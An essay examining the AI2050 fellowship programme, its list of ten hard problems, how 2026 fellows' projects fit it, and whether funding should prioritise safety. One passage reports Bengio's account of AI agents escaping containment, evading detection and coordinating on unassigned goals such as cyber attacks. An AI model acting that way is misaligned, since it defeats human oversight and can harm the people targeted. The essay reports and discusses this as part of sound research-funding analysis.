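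*Getting AI Right*, the introduction to the *Daedalus* issue on AI (Manyika, 2022), separates shortcomings that can harm people, such as biased or false outputs, from things that AI could not yet do, such as reasoning about causes. The list of hard problems has the same division, with the harmful shortcomings under problem 2 and the missing abilities under problem 1. At least four contributors to the issue have become Senior Fellows: Stuart Russell, Daniela Rus, Fei-Fei Li and Yejin Choi. All four are prominent enough that almost any panel might have chosen them, but the overlap suggests that the list and some of the awards came from the same circle of experts.

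Manyika joined Google in early 2022, around the time the first version of the list appeared. The list doesn't obviously favour the company, since it includes several subjects awkward for a large AI company, such as network effects and races to deploy AI at the expense of safety.

### A review of the ten problems

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) turns each problem into a research agenda and identifies significant work from 2017 to 2022. It also considers whether the problems might be "wicked", meaning so tangled and poorly defined that they have no final solution, and concludes that there is hope for partial solutions to more precisely defined versions of them.

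Fellows have to narrow the problems in a similar way. Roger Grosse's work on rare, harmful behaviour, for example, addresses one narrow version of problem 3. Reviewers therefore have to judge a question the candidate has chosen, and the list is little help in deciding whether it is better than another candidate's.

The June 2023 version of the list mentions AGI in its first problem, but Leech and colleagues, whose review covered the literature up to January 2023, worded that problem without it. The revision may have added AGI, although the reviewers could have shortened the original wording.

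They warned that many of their claims about the limits of AI could be out of date within a year or two. The list has probably aged better, because it names broad areas and gives only short examples. Two of its 2023 examples, AI systems that use tools and groups of interacting AI agents, are central to several projects that AI2050 chose in 2026.

### Matching the 2026 projects to the list

AI2050's pages about individual fellows include a "Hard Problem" label. Juan Carlos Perdomo's is "Responsibility", one of the four groups, which covers two of the ten problems. That label is the only official classification behind the table below. The problem numbers are unofficial and come from comparing the examples on the list with descriptions of the projects by Schmidt Sciences, ELLIS, the University of Toronto, Moore and Halpern and Kohlhaas.

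| Fellow | Project | Closest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Francis Bach | An external system that audits the actions of AI systems | 2, 3 |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Models that learn about cause and effect by acting and experimenting | 1, 4 |
| Sendhil Mullainathan | Turning patterns that AI can detect into testable theories | 1, 4 |
| Sahar Abdelnabi | Defences against excessive trust between AI agents | 2, 3 |
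| Chris Maddison | Methods that make better use of scarce data in drug discovery | 4 |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Safer behaviour in general-purpose robots | 2, 3 |
| Akari Asai | AI agents that help scientists use literature, data and laboratory tools | 1, 4 |
| Juan Carlos Perdomo | Fair and reliable use of AI in allocating public services | 2, 7 |

Some of these matches are easy to see. Schölkopf's work fits problem 1, where the list gives causal reasoning as an example, and problem 4, because he wants his models to support scientific discovery. Mullainathan's project also fits both, since new scientific theories appear under problem 1.

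Other projects are harder to place under a single problem. Bach's auditing system would compare an AI system's behaviour with explicit safety constraints, then assess whether the evidence supports an action or the system should defer. For today's systems this mostly concerns reliability, but it could become a way to control much more powerful ones. Abdelnabi's work fits both security and alignment, and the list also gives multi-agent systems as an example under problem 1.

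The official labels don't resolve such cases, because making AI more powerful and making it safe both fall under Capabilities. AI2050's *Surya Ganguli* gives that label to a project on explainable and trustworthy AI, although explainability is one of the examples under problem 2. Counting the fellows with each label therefore wouldn't show how much AI2050 spends on safety.

### How far the list narrows the field

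All eight projects fit the list easily, and all but one fit at least two problems. This is unsurprising, since problem 1 covers most basic research on AI and problem 4 covers the use of AI in nearly any science, from medicine to space exploration. Alex Damian, a mathematician at MIT, won a 2026 fellowship for a project on effective model training, a central topic in machine learning that would suit almost any grant programme in the field.

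The list of hard problems would probably exclude a project to make online advertising more profitable, or a chemistry project unrelated to AI. But few people would nominate either for AI2050, so the list can't do much to narrow a pool of serious candidates. Reviewers must rely mostly on their judgement of the person and the project, or on priorities that AI2050 has not published.

The list of hard problems may widen the range of candidates more than it narrows it. A typical computer science grant would not cover Keynes's question about how to live well without economic pressure, or treaties between rival powers. Problems 5 to 10 give economists, philosophers and political scientists a clear place in the programme. Fellows from these fields include David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and Jeffrey Ding, who studies technology and competition between great powers.

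### Breadth or a focus on safety

The co-chairs defend this breadth by arguing that a good future needs benefits as well as protection from harm. In the University of Toronto's *Alan Aspuru-Guzik and Sheila McIlraith named AI2050 Senior Fellows*, Manyika says that fellows work on both the "opportunities and challenges" in the motivating question. When the programme announced the 2026 fellows, Eric Schmidt similarly said he wanted researchers to "confront risks before they become crises" and also to make AI a force for scientific discovery.

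This breadth follows from the motivating question. If researchers prevented every disaster but AI cured no diseases and made only a few countries richer, few people in 2050 would call it "hugely beneficial". As a small example of uneven benefits, Leech and colleagues note that commercial object-recognition systems seem to work better in wealthy households than in poor ones. A programme concerned only with catastrophic risks might never fund work on that. Breadth is also a hedge, because the founders could not know in 2022 which problems would matter most.

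No critic of AI2050 seems to have published an objection to its breadth, so the case for concentrating on safety has to come from people writing about AI in general. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio described recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment, tried to evade detection and coordinated on goals that nobody had given them, including cyber attacks. The same month, Osborne and Barez argued in *Flying blind into the AI age* that researchers urgently need better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI. If they are right, a funder with a limited budget has good reason to put these problems before drug discovery or the mathematics of training.

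Philanthropic money like AI2050's could also make a much bigger difference to a neglected area of safety research than to general capabilities. Leech and colleagues put private investment in AI at about $96 billion in 2023. The $16 million for AI2050's 2026 cohort is about one six-thousandth of that, so spending it on general capabilities would add very little to what companies already do. For the same reason, AI2050 is unlikely to be speeding up dangerous AI by much.

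Schmidt Sciences can reply that it funds safety in other ways. Its slides list a separate programme, Trustworthy AI, for technical work on testing and evaluating large language models. They also list AI benchmarking and interpretability, the study of how models work internally, among its "explorations" for 2026. In February 2025, AI2050 reported that Schmidt Sciences had awarded $10 million for AI safety research, slightly less than the $12 million it had announced for the 2024 fellows. AI2050's breadth is easier to defend as part of this larger portfolio than if the fellowships were Schmidt Sciences' only spending on AI.

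A strict safety programme would also face difficult decisions, because one award can support both safety research and work that might make safety harder. Ganguli hopes to explain how language models reason, which could help people check and correct them. He is also studying how models can "recursively improve themselves", and Manyika's list includes the risks of self-improving systems as an example under problem 3.

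Safety deserves priority over general capabilities, where companies already have strong reasons to invest. The case for narrowing the programme is weaker for problems 5 to 10, because companies have less reason to pay for independent research on competition or international agreements, and some of that research would also reduce the risks that worry Bengio. AI2050 could drop most of problem 1 and still be a broad programme.

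### What counts as hard to fund

The "hard to fund" criterion seems odd given some fellows' CVs. Before Ganguli joined AI2050, he received a Sloan fellowship, a Simons Investigator Award, a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation and several other grants and prizes, including a Schmidt Science Polymath award from the same philanthropy that runs AI2050. Mullainathan has a MacArthur "genius grant", which recipients can spend as they like, and sits on the MacArthur Foundation's board.

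One reply is that the criterion applies to projects rather than people. Most research grants pay for a particular piece of work, so a professor who holds several may still have no money for an unusual new idea. Ganguli's project combines AI with neuroscience and control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft. Reviewers from any one of those fields might like their own part but feel unable to judge the rest. Mullainathan received his MacArthur grant in 2002, so it probably pays for little of his research now.

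This is a reasonable defence, but it is weaker for the Polymath award, a large grant meant for exploring new directions. Unless Ganguli had already spent or committed the money, he could probably have started an unusual project without AI2050.

The criteria for Senior Fellows are also in tension, because they call for both established leaders and hard-to-fund work, and established leaders can usually raise money more easily than anyone else in their field. A strict test of "hard to fund" would favour less famous people with equally good ideas. In practice, the phrase may serve mainly as a hint to nominees to propose a project they could not get a government agency to fund.

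To judge properly whether a project is hard to fund, reviewers would need to know whether other funders had rejected it, or whether it would go ahead anyway on a smaller scale. AI2050 may ask nominees for this information, but it has not explained how it makes this judgment.
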